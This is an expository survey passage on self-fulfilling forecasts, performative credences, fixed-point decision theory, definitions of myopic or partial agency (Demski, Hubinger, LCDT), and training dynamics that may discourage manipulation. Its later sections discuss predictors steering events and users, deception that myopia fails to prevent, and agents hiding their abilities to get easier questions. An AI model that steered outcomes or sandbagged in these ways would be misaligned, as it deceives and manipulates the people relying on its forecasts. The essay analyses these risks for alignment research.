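In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes taking the choice away from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The bank example rules out the natural requirement, which is to report the smallest set that still contains the true probability once the set is public. The sets {10%} and {90%} both qualify and have no probability in common, so there is no single smallest set.

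Heitzig therefore asks for more. Someone who hears a set C may settle on any part of it, C′, and act on that. Let f(C′) be the probability that results. The oracle's answer must contain exactly the probabilities that can arise in this way:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

The empty set is a subset of C and stands for no answer, so C always contains the baseline, the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. A larger C has more subsets, so the right-hand side never loses members as C grows. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an equation with this property has a smallest solution, which the oracle reports. If the answer has no effect on the event, that solution contains only the baseline.

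Suppose the oracle may report only intervals, higher forecasts never make the event less likely, and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers within it would. The oracle's answer then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there. If the bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper says nothing, and retraining from 30% would lead to 10%, the answer is "10% to 30%".

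With a baseline of 65%, however, the answer would be "65% to 90%". Whatever determines the baseline therefore also selects the fixed point. Heitzig offers a second version that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast, but for the bank this gives "10% to 90%", which gives depositors very little information.

In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success depends on what its founder and investors hear. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. Vague answers unsettle the founder, which violates the condition on ranges. If solutions don't have to be intervals, the smallest one contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. The second version gives 0.10 to 0.90.

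Designers still have to choose between the two versions and decide which kinds of set to allow, but they do so in advance, when other people can inspect their decisions, and the oracle has nothing left to select. Heitzig suggests the method as a tie-breaking rule for Scientist AI, a proposed design for predictors without goals. The main practical difficulty is estimating f, because the oracle has to predict how people would react to every answer it might give but only observes their reaction to the answer it gave.

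## Beliefs that ignore the effects of being held

Private beliefs can affect the events they are about, just as published forecasts can. A speaker who expects to stumble over her words is more likely to stumble. A belief can also affect how many other truths a person learns. In a standard philosophical example, an atheist scientist could win a large grant from a religious foundation if she sincerely believed in God, and the research would teach her thousands of truths. Few people would say that the grant makes it reasonable for her to believe in God, even though accepting one false belief in exchange for so many true ones seems worthwhile if accuracy is the aim of belief.

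Epistemic consequentialists hold that a belief is rational if it serves goals such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* says this approach has some initial plausibility. Philosophers of science also use it to explain how science can succeed even if individual scientists act irrationally. In the formal version, a person has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each proposition, and a scoring rule measures how far the credences are from the truth. James Joyce, Hilary Greaves and others used these scores to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability and that people should update them by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Like McCarthy's work on forecasters, these arguments assumed that holding a credence does not affect the facts.

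### Greaves's cases

Greaves dropped that assumption in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) and described several cases in which credences and facts depend on each other.

In the Promotion example, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

In the Leap example, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x.

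In the Embezzlement case, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. The colleague predicts her beliefs very reliably and may have scrambled some files before she read them, replacing each statement with its negation if a coin landed heads. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, the chance that he scrambled the files is x. Charlie would give each statement a credence of 1 if she knew the files were intact, and ½ if she knew he had scrambled them.

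In Imps, Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out to play. If Emily sets x to 0, despite plainly seeing the child, all ten will come out, and she can have perfectly accurate beliefs about them.

Adding up squared errors shows how much accuracy Emily gains from this "epistemic bribe". If she believes what she sees, she has no error about the first child, but each of the other ten is a coin toss, so the best she can do is give each a credence of ½, for a penalty of 0.25 each and 2.5 in total. If she sets her first credence to 0 and the other ten to 1, her total penalty is 1. Under this rule, taking the bribe lowers her penalty whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Other accuracy measures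 give different thresholds, but Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that for any measure one can construct a case in which taking a bribe improves total accuracy.

Epistemic versions of evidential and causal decision theory treat adopting a credence as an act and accuracy as its payoff. A deliberational version of the causal theory adds Skyrms's gradual process, in which the agent keeps revising her beliefs to match what she is leaning towards until they settle. Applied to these cases, the theories recommend the following:

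| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
| Embezzlement, many files | 0 in guilt, 1 in each statement | 1 in guilt, statements depend on her starting view | 1 in guilt, ½ in each statement |
| Imps | 0 for the child she sees, 1 for the rest | Same | Same |

In Promotion, ½ is the only credence that matches the chance it produces. In Leap, every credence matches the chance it produces and deliberation can settle on any of them, so the deliberational theory allows them all. The evidential and causal theories allow only 0 and 1, which have no expected penalty, while a credence of ½ has an expected penalty of 0.25. Greaves feels pulled both ways, because an extreme credence is sure to be correct but any other credence also fits the chance.

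The theories disagree about Embezzlement because Charlie's present belief cannot affect the files. An evidential believer doubts the theft because her doubt would be evidence that the files she read are accurate. A causal believer accepts the theft, but if she initially thought there was a 40% chance that the files were scrambled, she still gives each statement in them a credence of 0.8. That is too high, since a reliable predictor would have foreseen her certainty about the theft and scrambled the files. Deliberation lowers her credence in each statement to ½.

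In Imps, all three theories imply that Emily should take the bribe. Greaves concluded that a variant of the causal theory handles most of the cases well, but that no epistemic decision theory matches ordinary judgement in cases like Imps. On any plausible measure of overall accuracy, enough small gains on other propositions will outweigh a large error about one. This suggests that the ordinary idea of epistemic rationality is not consequentialist.

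### Trade-offs and self-defeating beliefs

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to such trade-offs in general. Critics of utilitarianism say that it wrongly justifies one person's suffering by other people's happiness. Berker argues that we get equally implausible trade-offs between propositions if we explain what people should believe by the value of having certain beliefs. Emily's evidence about the child in front of her doesn't get weaker just because ignoring it would improve her beliefs about ten other children.

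Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes another of Berker's cases, which involves no trade-off. A patient will recover if she believes she will, but her evidence is that 80% of people with her illness do not recover. She doesn't seem epistemically required to believe she will recover, even though the belief would be true. Berker's main target was reliabilism and similar views, which judge beliefs by how well the processes that form them lead to truth.

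In 2013 Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion from self-defeating beliefs: if rationality means getting as close to the truth as possible, it can require a person to break the laws of probability. His preferred examples are self-referential, but Carr gives a causal version. Suppose you will manage a handstand if your credence that you will is ½ or less, and fail if it is higher. If you set that credence to ½ and your credence that you will fail to 0, you succeed, and your total squared penalty is 0.25. Any pair of credences that adds up to 1, as the laws of probability require, has a penalty of at least 0.5.

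Caie did not think cases like these clearly refute consequentialism, because in ethics a simple theory that gives the right answer in most central cases may be worth keeping despite a few surprising results, and epistemology might be similar. But in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, he raises a more general difficulty. To calculate the expected accuracy of adopting a credence, a person needs opinions about how things would turn out if she adopted it, and people often can't even entertain all the relevant possibilities. As a result, in a large class of cases, consequentialism implies that every set of credences is permissible, that none is, or that the question has no answer.

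### Judging the belief by its fit

Konek and Levinstein think we can keep accuracy as the basic epistemic good without recommending the bribe. They begin with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a man shopping from a list and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her notes. Desires and beliefs differ in their "direction of fit" in the same way. An act is good to the extent that it makes the world match what someone wants, while a belief is good to the extent that it matches the world.

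Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A rational person prefers whatever she estimates to be most valuable.
2. The value of an act lies in what it brings about, so she should judge the act of adopting a credence by the accuracy it would cause.
3. The value of a state of belief lies in its accuracy, so she should judge the state by how well it fits the world as she takes it to be.
4. Epistemic rationality concerns states of belief. A person is irrational if she prefers another state to her own, or if her evidence says that she should.

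They support the last step by pointing out that many acts affect accuracy. Building a particle accelerator or reading your sister's diary might improve your beliefs, but nobody is epistemically irrational for not doing so. Someone who recommends acts for the accuracy they produce is giving practical advice to a person who cares only about accuracy.

Suppose Emily accepts the bribe. All eleven children are now outside, so she should estimate that assigning credence 1 to each child being outside would be perfectly accurate, and therefore better than her own state. If she did so, each of the other ten children would again have only a ½ chance of coming out, but this doesn't matter when she is judging how well a state fits the present facts. The only state she could hold without preferring another is the honest one, with credence 1 for the child she sees and ½ for each of the rest.

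A performatively stable forecast passes this test, while the bribe corresponds to a performatively optimal forecast. The test permits any credence in Leap but only ½ in Promotion. In Promotion, if Alice's credence is 0.8, her chance is 0.2, so she should prefer a credence of 0.2. But if her credence were 0.2, her chance would be 0.8.

The test needs an extra principle to rule out accepting the bribe. Once Emily accepts it, she is certain that there is no child in front of her, and her beliefs look perfectly accurate by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the objective chances she knows about, even where her credences contradict them. They concede that the principle is not fully general, because someone could construct a case that rewards her for false beliefs about the chances themselves.

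The account also gives up some accuracy, because it requires Emily to stay in a state with a penalty of 2.5 when she knows how to reach one with a penalty of 1. Konek and Levinstein compare the bribe to buying your partner socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift then matches her wishes, but you produced the match in the wrong way.

In some cases every credence fails the test. If Alice is certain to be promoted when her credence is below ½ and certain not to be otherwise, she should always prefer a different credence. Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't avoid being irrational, and say that similar situations arise in practical life. For example, Betsy should have different preferences whatever her current ones are. She must choose between two buttons while a sensor reads her preferences. If she prefers one button, it pays her $50 and the other would pay $100.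 If she has no preference, the first button pays $10 and the second pays nothing.

Joyce also distinguishes the act of adopting credences from the state that results. He appeals to ratification, testing whether a set of credences still looks best once a person holds it, as Jeffrey does for choices. He compares Caie's case to a pill that makes people take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would advise taking the pill before the prediction is made, but would still call the later choice of one box irrational. Similarly, it might be beneficial to acquire incoherent credences that are defective once you have them. This view preserves the laws of probability, but it implies that good advice about what to become can lead to an irrational state.

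### What the accuracy proofs measure

Carr thinks Joyce's distinction fails when a belief makes itself true. Suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can. If you had no reason to lean either way and you conditionalize on this, your credence will be ½. But a credence of 0 or 1 is certain to be accurate, and neither is defective in the way that incoherent credences are. The only objection to holding one of them is that you reached it by a bad method of updating, but that is the method you would use to maximize accuracy.

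This seems to contradict the proof by Greaves and David Wallace that conditionalization uniquely maximizes expected accuracy. Carr explains that the proof uses a different quantity from the expected value of ordinary decision theory, which averages an act's value over the situations that might arise if someone performed it. Greaves and Wallace score each set of credences in every possible world, including worlds where nobody holds those credences, and weight the scores by the worlds' present probabilities.

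| Credence in the handstand | Expected penalty if you adopt it | Penalty in the proof, from a starting credence of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

You know that a credence of 1 will be perfectly accurate if you adopt it, so its expected penalty should be zero. The proof gives 0.5 because half of the probability is on worlds in which you fail, where a credence of 1 would be entirely wrong. Carr concludes that this quantity measures how well a mathematical function fits various worlds, whether or not anyone has the credences it describes, and so isn't the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs.

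The quantity used in the proof can also be higher when you are ignorant about yourself. Suppose you think it equally likely that you will or won't hold a particular credence tomorrow. A correct belief tomorrow about whether you hold it would give you one more true belief at no loss. But calculated today, the quantity is higher if you will be 50% sure that you hold it than if you will be certain either way.

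Carr still prefers the rule in the proof, because it follows the evidence. The yoga teacher's statement is neutral between success and failure, so it would be odd if it supported only certainty of success or certainty of failure. You might also have good evidence, from past experience or a brain scan, that you tend to be unsure in situations like this. But Carr gives up the explanation that made the proofs attractive. If rational credences can be predictably less accurate than others you could have adopted, the aim of accuracy does not explain why you should have them, and the rule needs another justification.

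Konek and Levinstein would reply that a state can be worth assessing even if nobody is in it. They call their view fully consequentialist because the value of a state determines whether it is rational. Caie classes the view as non-consequentialist because it ignores what adopting the state would bring about. Much of this dispute is about the word "consequentialist", but one of Carr's examples creates a substantive problem for Konek and Levinstein's view. Suppose that a credence of 0.79 in H makes the chance of H 0.79, while any other credence makes the chance differ from that credence by 0.5. Only 0.79 passes their test, though nothing about H itself seems to support that number over any other.

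Richard Pettigrew, by contrast, defends consequentialism. The most direct defence accepts that Emily should take the bribe. It explains the contrary judgement by saying that following the evidence is nearly always the best way to be accurate, so it can feel like a rule with no exceptions. This defence keeps the simple explanation of why accuracy matters, but gives up the idea that rejecting conclusive evidence is always irrational. *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, a review of a collection with essays by Pettigrew, Joyce and Caie, says that technical achievements in this field have sometimes obscured the philosophical issues.

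### Choosing among accurate beliefs

In Leap, Bob could be certain of falling or certain of crossing, and either belief would be correct, so accuracy alone gives him no reason to prefer one. In Abram Demski's FixDT (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", Bob chooses between them according to his goals. Scott Garrabrant came up with the name, and Demski credits him first for the ideas.

A FixDT agent starts with a function b that maps any probabilities p the agent might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. The agent may adopt only a fixed point, where b(p) = p. If b has several fixed points, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility. So if Bob wants to cross, he becomes certain that he will.

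The only fixed point in Imps is the honest state, so the agent has to refuse the bribe. Alice must likewise settle at ½, however much she wants to be promoted. Demski requires b to be continuous so that a fixed point always exists. In the version of Promotion where Alice's chance jumps at ½, the agent would have to replace the jump with a steep slope. Demski justifies this on the grounds that an agent can know itself only so precisely.

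The online post *On decision-prediction fixed points* applies a similar idea to self-confidence. People who think they are competent believe they can improve, so they work at it, while people who think they are incompetent may stop trying and get worse. Either belief can be true of the person who holds it, and the post recommends choosing the more productive one.

Suppose a student's confidence affects her chance of passing an exam, and that 20%, 50% and 80% are all correct once she believes them. At any other confidence below 50%, her chance is closer to 20% than her confidence is, and above 50%, it is closer to 80%. Under FixDT, she should believe 80%, but not 100%, because that would be wishful thinking. A student who starts at 40% and keeps adjusting to her results would drift down to 20%.

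One commenter on the self-confidence post objected that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. Another compared a person to two agents sharing a skull, one that makes plans and one that prefers to lie in bed. Predicting what the second agent will do does not stop it from doing it. In FixDT's terms, 80% may not be a fixed point for a student like this.

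The student also has to learn which beliefs are fixed points, and Demski shows why this is difficult. Suppose the student also takes seriously a false theory on which her chance is always halfway between her confidence and 20%. If she gives this theory enough weight, 80% no longer looks like a fixed point, so she settles at 20%. At that confidence, the true and false theories both predict 20%, so she can never tell them apart from her results. Demski argues that agents can learn "attractive" fixed points such as 80%, where nearby beliefs lead to outcomes even closer to the fixed point. They probably can't learn "repulsive" ones such as 50%, even though a repulsive fixed point may sometimes be the best available.

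In the comments on FixDT, one reader saw nothing wrong with settling for attractive fixed points and sketched how an agent could use them to learn which of two devices it controls. Another thought the problem was no worse than an ordinary failure to explore, in which an agent never learns whether some untried action, such as a handstand under a full moon, would create utopia. Demski accepted the comparison but replied that exploration is more restricted here, because an agent that may hold only beliefs it thinks are fixed points can't confirm a fixed point it doesn't already believe in without breaking that rule.

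An agent using FixDT is a partial agent when determining which beliefs to consider and a full agent when choosing among them. It won't adopt an inaccurate belief for the sake of its effects, but it chooses between accurate beliefs by their effects. Berker's patient could therefore believe she will recover because she wants to recover. An epistemologist who thinks only evidence should determine belief would still reject this.

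### Why self-fulfilling predictions hide mistakes

Someone can hold an accurate belief without understanding the situation. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because of how people or machines used it. They trace typical cases to a "process mistake", in which someone treats a part of the world as independent of their own activity when that activity influences it. Someone who makes this mistake doesn't realize they have an influence, whereas a partial agent may knowingly ignore it.

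King and Mertens's main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. The researchers gave pupils at an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it identified children who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, the researchers had picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, these children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others. King and Mertens note that later reviewers caution against overstating the size of such effects.

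A teacher who trusted the list would have seen its predictions come true. If the children had done no better than their classmates, she might have questioned the test. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal, because people and machines usually look for mistakes only when a prediction turns out false. So she could go on believing that the test had measured something about the children, when the difference came from how their teachers treated them.

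Sometimes a prediction changes only the measurement of what it predicts. If police send more patrols to a predicted crime hotspot, they may record more crime there even if people behave as before. The new records then appear to confirm the prediction. If the patrols deterred crime and crime were measured independently, the prediction would be self-defeating and its error would be visible.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if it would have come true anyway. A teacher who expects a student to succeed might set her harder work, and the student might succeed because of it, even though she would otherwise have found another source of motivation. Detecting the teacher's influence requires knowing how the student would have done without the prediction, which the record of accurate predictions doesn't show.

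## Attempts to define myopia and partial agency exactly

An exact definition should sort agents into partial and full ones. The proposals so far disagree about some simple cases, including these three:

- A phone keyboard predicts each word a user will type and gets a score for each prediction. An honest prediction scores 6 points on average. A slightly worse one scores 5, but it nudges the user towards a stock phrase, which adds 4 points to the score for the next word. The keyboard always predicts honestly.
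- A saver discounts exponentially, so that each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier.
- Every month, a newspaper forecasts whether some new business will survive its first year. This month it is a ferry service. Investors read the forecast, and either 30% or 95% would turn out to be accurate. The expected squared penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and about 0.05 for 95%, so the newspaper publishes 95%.

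The keyboard leaves an effect of its predictions unused, while the newspaper exploits one.

### Weights on rewards

In *Defining Myopia* (2019), Demski starts from absolute myopia, which means choosing each output only for the next reward, and looks for a broader notion. An agent makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. A "generalized objective" specifies the weight fₙ(i) that the agent gives reward i when making decision n. The agent is myopic if these weights can't be written as a function of i alone.

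Exponential discounting passes this test, so the saver is not myopic. At decision n, the saver gives reward i a weight of 0.9^(i−n), which equals 0.9^i divided by 0.9^n. Dividing every weight by the same number never changes which plan looks best, so the weights can be written as 0.9^i, which does not depend on n.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent's plans stay the same over time in every environment if and only if, at each step, its weights on the remaining rewards are a constant multiple of its original weights. If the weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition.

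Suppose an agent can have 10 points at step 3 or 15 points at step 4. The table shows what it prefers at step 1 and what it does at step 3.

| Discounting | Weight of reward i at decision n | Preference at step 1 | Choice at step 3 | Myopic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | None | Takes 10 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + i − n) for i ≥ n | Wait for 15 | Takes 10 | Yes |
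| Hyperbolic, fixed at the start | 1/i | Wait for 15 | Waits | No |
| Exponential | 0.9^(i−n) for i ≥ n | Wait for 15 | Waits | No |

The hyperbolic agent changes its mind because at step 1 it values the later reward at 3.75 and the earlier one at 3.33, but at step 3 it values them at 7.5 and 10. Many people likewise prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

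Such reversals can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the present reward and the next one. It can collect a single prize, which is worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. At every step the agent plans to collect the prize one step later, so it never collects it. An absolutely myopic agent would collect the ½ at the first step.

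The keyboard is absolutely myopic because it gives no weight to the scores of later words. The newspaper is too, as long as it considers only the score of its current forecast. Absolute myopia stops a predictor from giving up accuracy today to make tomorrow's question easier, but the predictor can still choose today's forecast for its effect on the event being forecast, because that effect changes the reward it is supposed to pursue. Demski concluded that generalized objectives do not capture directionality, which requires distinguishing between two ways of getting the same reward, such as predicting an event and influencing it.

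### Decisions that cooperate with each other

Weights alone do not determine what an agent does, because the best choice at one step can depend on choices at other steps. Demski suggested that, after enough learning, each decision should be roughly the best response to the others, taking earlier ones as given. The decisions also must not be coordinated for mutual benefit, or together they would be like those of a single far-sighted agent.

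*Open Problems with Myopia* shows how this could happen. A button gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But the agent may assume that it reasoned the same way in the previous episode. In that case, if it presses now, it probably pressed then too, and its result for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its result is 0. So it refrains, even though it gives no weight to the future.

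Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. If pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that step will not press.

Even the saver's consistent weights do not guarantee consistent plans. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem once every few decades, with a predictor that knows the saver about as well as it knows itself. In each round, the saver takes both boxes, because any damage to its reputation is too far off to matter. But it would choose to bind itself to take one box in later rounds. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this case, because their environments respond to an agent's actions and not to predictions of its policy.

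### Episodes and memory

Demski had earlier treated myopia as much the same as learning from separate episodes. Rohin Shah's comment on *Partial Agency* explained myopia by the assumption that training examples are independent, and this led Demski to distinguish myopia from episodic learning.

If a card player gets a freshly shuffled hand in every game and nothing carries over, a far-sighted player and a myopic one will play identically, because how they play one hand can't affect the next. Myopia makes a difference only when one game can affect another, as the keyboard's predictions can affect what users type. If users typed the same words whatever the keyboard predicted, honest probabilities for each next word would also give the best expected score for the whole message.

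Myopia also differs from a lack of memory. The keyboard can use everything the user has typed so far while ignoring its scores on future words. A chess program, by contrast, can choose its move from the present position alone while planning to win forty moves later.

### Refusing improvements

Demski's other definition calls an agent myopic if it refuses some Pareto improvements, which are changes that raise at least one reward without lowering any. The agent that never collects its prize is an example, since taking ½ at the first step would raise one reward and lower none. The two definitions are related because an agent that takes every Pareto improvement behaves as if it used the same set of weights for every decision.

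This definition can also describe a missing kind of influence that the weights don't capture. Suppose a second newspaper refits its forecasts to past results and settles on 30% for the ferry. It could improve its score by publishing 95%, without worsening its score on anything else, so it is refusing a Pareto improvement.

Demski still found the definition unsatisfying because it describes only what an agent fails to do. A newspaper that deliberately ignores its influence on investors gets the same label as one that is too incompetent to notice it. Generalized objectives at least describe what a myopic agent is trying to achieve at each step. An agent also has to discover what situation it is in before it can find the available improvements, so the definition would have to be about which improvements it eventually learns to take.

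A further problem is that the Pareto definition counts the keyboard as myopic only if we leave out the first word. If the keyboard steered the user at every word, it would gain 3 points on each word after the first but lose 1 on the first, because no earlier prediction had made that word easier. Steering is therefore not a Pareto improvement, and the honest keyboard refuses no Pareto improvement. It behaves just like a saver who multiplies rewards by 0.2 at each step, for whom 4 extra points on the next word are worth only 0.8 now, less than the 1 point lost on the current word.

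### Goals about outputs

Replying to Demski's definitions, Hubinger argued that even absolute myopia was too weak to prevent deception. He distinguished agents by what their objectives are about: the state of the world, the agent's own experience, or the agent's output. He thought an objective about the world could too easily lead to full agency. An agent that valued its own experience might gather resources to simulate itself having the experiences it wanted. He preferred an objective that depends only on the output, not its effects.

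A newspaper could have such an objective if it aimed to print whatever number a particular statistician would write down. It would then have no reason to favour 95% for its effect on investors, unless the statistician would favour it for that reason.

Demski objected that any goal about outcomes can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. If each possible output has a value equal to the expected value of its consequences, the agent behaves exactly as before. For the ferry, this gives "30%" a value of −0.21 and "95%" a value of −0.05. The newspaper's goal now refers only to printed numbers, and the newspaper still prints 95%. Demski supposed that Hubinger had only sufficiently simple output goals in mind. Hubinger replied that simplicity was probably not the right criterion, and that what matters is whether the objective "goes through" the consequences of the output.

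The condition is therefore about how an agent works out what to do, which observers cannot determine from its behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the related point that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function (one that ignores the future), so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. It also distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only present results, from myopic thinking, which such training may or may not produce.

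Another commenter added that "output" should mean the result of the program as its code defines it. If it meant the physical contents of some memory cells, a goal about outputs would be a goal about a small part of the world, and the agent might try to protect or alter those cells.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) turns these distinctions into a formal classification. It separates the agent from its environment and defines utility over four kinds of object: environment states, observations, internal states and actions. It also introduces "structural" agents, which choose a rule for turning internal states into actions and value the rule itself, for instance by how closely it matches some target function. A purely structural agent can behave identically to a myopic agent that values actions according to its internal state, with the two differing only in how they reach their decisions.

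Structural agents can still have a reason to influence the world. How closely a rule matches its target usually depends on which questions come up, and people choose questions partly based on what they think a system can answer. An agent that recognizes this could score better by hiding its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions.

### Specifying what stays fixed

The forum user Tetraspace proposed a formalization closer to the stop-gradient. The reward R(x, y(x)) has the same structure as the loss in the fuel-queue example. A myopic agent chooses the small change δx that most improves R(x + δx, y(x)), but then receives R(x + δx, y(x + δx)).

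For the keyboard, y is the score of the next word. If s is the amount of steering, the present word scores 6 − s and the next gains 4s. Reducing s by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the present word's score and takes 0.4 from the next, so a change that looks like an improvement when y is held fixed lowers the total by 0.3. For the newspaper, y can be the ferry's chance of survival. Holding it fixed removes the reason to prefer one accurate forecast to another, so this formalization can represent directionality as well as myopia. It can also reproduce Demski's weights if a share of each reward goes into the part the agent considers and the rest goes into y.

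Whoever applies the formalization chooses y, so the saver counts as partial only if R is the undiscounted total. Tetraspace also considered agents that are uncertain about their reward. If an agent's influence through y is equally likely to help or hurt, and the expected effect is zero, the agent will act as if y were fixed. An agent that doesn't know how y affects its reward can therefore behave the same way as one with a policy of ignoring y.

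*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives a general rule for choosing what to hold fixed. It judges Demski's definitions too weak to prevent deception. It also notes that a simple time limit is hard to set, because a short one may make an agent useless and a long one may leave room for deception. LCDT is a version of causal decision theory. Before deciding, the agent cuts the last link in every causal path from its current decision to any other agent's decision or to its own future decisions. It then uses fixed prior expectations for those decisions.

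An LCDT newspaper would treat the investors' choices as independent of its forecast, so it would have no reason to publish 95% to attract them. But if a forecast above 90% automatically released a government grant, with no agent's decision in between, LCDT would not remove that link from the newspaper's model, and the newspaper could exploit it. LCDT also depends on correctly identifying the agents. If the newspaper modelled investors as collections of cells and counted none of them as agents, it would not treat the investors' choices as independent of its forecast.

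An LCDT agent can still learn that its actions affect people, because it makes the cuts only when it decides. But it can't use this knowledge, so it would see no point in asking someone to open a door. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests using such agents mainly to simulate other decision-makers.

### Choosing a definition

Whether the training of language models counts as myopic depends on the definition. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) argues that the training goal of models like GPT is blind to consequences, because the training text was written independently of the model's outputs. This no longer holds when models train on text that AI systems wrote. The paper also argues that the goal doesn't discourage thought about the future, because a model can predict the next word better by considering where a passage is going, and that it isn't myopic about value, because training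 optimizes accuracy over the whole sequence.

Generalized objectives best suit questions about time, such as whether a saver will keep to a plan or a predictive keyboard will make one prediction worse to improve the next. The Pareto definition is more useful for measuring what an agent gives up than for designing an agent. Someone who wants forecasts that don't steer events needs to specify which channel of influence is forbidden, as Tetraspace's formalization does, or build a predictor whose goal doesn't depend on the consequences of its predictions. LCDT suits the narrower aim of preventing an agent from planning to influence other agents, provided it can recognize them.

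## Why a learning process may favour partial optimization

In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company has a machine that learns to predict almost anything. An intern worries that some predictions make themselves true, and that when several would, the machine must somehow end up giving one of them. A mathematician points out that the machine only adjusts its answers to look more like past observations and doesn't plan for a high score. The fear behind the story is that a system trained to predict well will learn to make the world easier to predict. Demski later said he didn't intend any of the characters to have the whole answer.

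### The free-rider argument

In *Partial Agency*, Demski had already argued that ordinary training works against such a strategy. Suppose the phone keyboard goes on learning from what its users type. Its network has many components, and training strengthens the ones that lower the loss. One component, the manipulator, distorts each prediction slightly to nudge the user towards stock phrases. This adds 0.1 to its loss on the present word and takes 0.5 off the loss on the next word. These figures are only an illustration, since Demski's argument needs just a small loss now and a large gain later. It goes as follows:

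1. After the present word, the training update weakens the manipulator, because an honest prediction would have had a lower loss.
2. The next word is easier to predict. The next update strengthens the components that predicted it well.
3. That update does not strengthen the earlier nudge, because it takes the user's word as given and ignores why the word was easy.
4. Any honest component that can predict stock phrases gets the same benefit of 0.5 without paying the 0.1.
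5. The manipulator therefore falls behind the honest components by 0.1 every round, and they eventually replace it.

If an ordinary word costs 1.0, the losses per word are:

| Component | While the manipulator has influence | After it has lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | 0.6 | – |
| Honest component | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The network as a whole would do better if the manipulator stayed. Demski compares the honest components to parasites because they benefit from the manipulation until it collapses.

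As in Tetraspace's formalization, each update includes the penalty for steering but leaves out steering's effect on the next word. A reinforcement learner that credited earlier actions with later rewards could account for both.

Demski allows for one exception. The same component might both nudge users towards a phrase and then predict it, and training would then strengthen both behaviours together. He calls this situation fragile because it lasts only until other components learn to predict the phrase without nudging users.

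### The same argument for Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of many hypotheses, each weighted by its probability. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a hypothesis's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, an extra loss of 0.1 multiplies its odds against its rival by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Both hypotheses receive the benefit of 0.5, so it cancels out of the odds.

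A manipulator that starts with 90% of the weight against one honest rival falls to 50% after 22 rounds, 10% after 44 and about 1% after 66. If the published forecast sways people only while the manipulator has most of the weight, the manipulator's influence on them ends after 22 rounds.

Demski applied this argument to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more initial weight. The method scores a hypothesis only on its predictions, regardless of how much influence the hypothesis had when people heard the forecast.

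The argument needs four assumptions. First, steering must worsen the score in the round when it happens. A forecaster choosing between two accurate, self-fulfilling forecasts loses nothing by steering, so the argument gives no reason to expect that it won't use the choice to steer. Second, there must be rivals that can use the easier data nearly as well as the manipulator. If the nudge reduced honest components' loss by only 0.3, to 0.7, the manipulator would win with a loss of 0.6. Third, the learner must credit each answer only with its own score. Fourth, training must last long enough for small differences to add up.

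### Independent samples and shared data

Rohin Shah thought a simpler fact explained most of this. Learning algorithms generally treat their data points as independent samples, so they cannot represent how one answer influences the next question. In reinforcement learning, each data point is an episode, and the algorithm ignores the effects of one episode on another. When a program learns a game from transcripts of separate matches, it likewise treats the opponent's policy as fixed.

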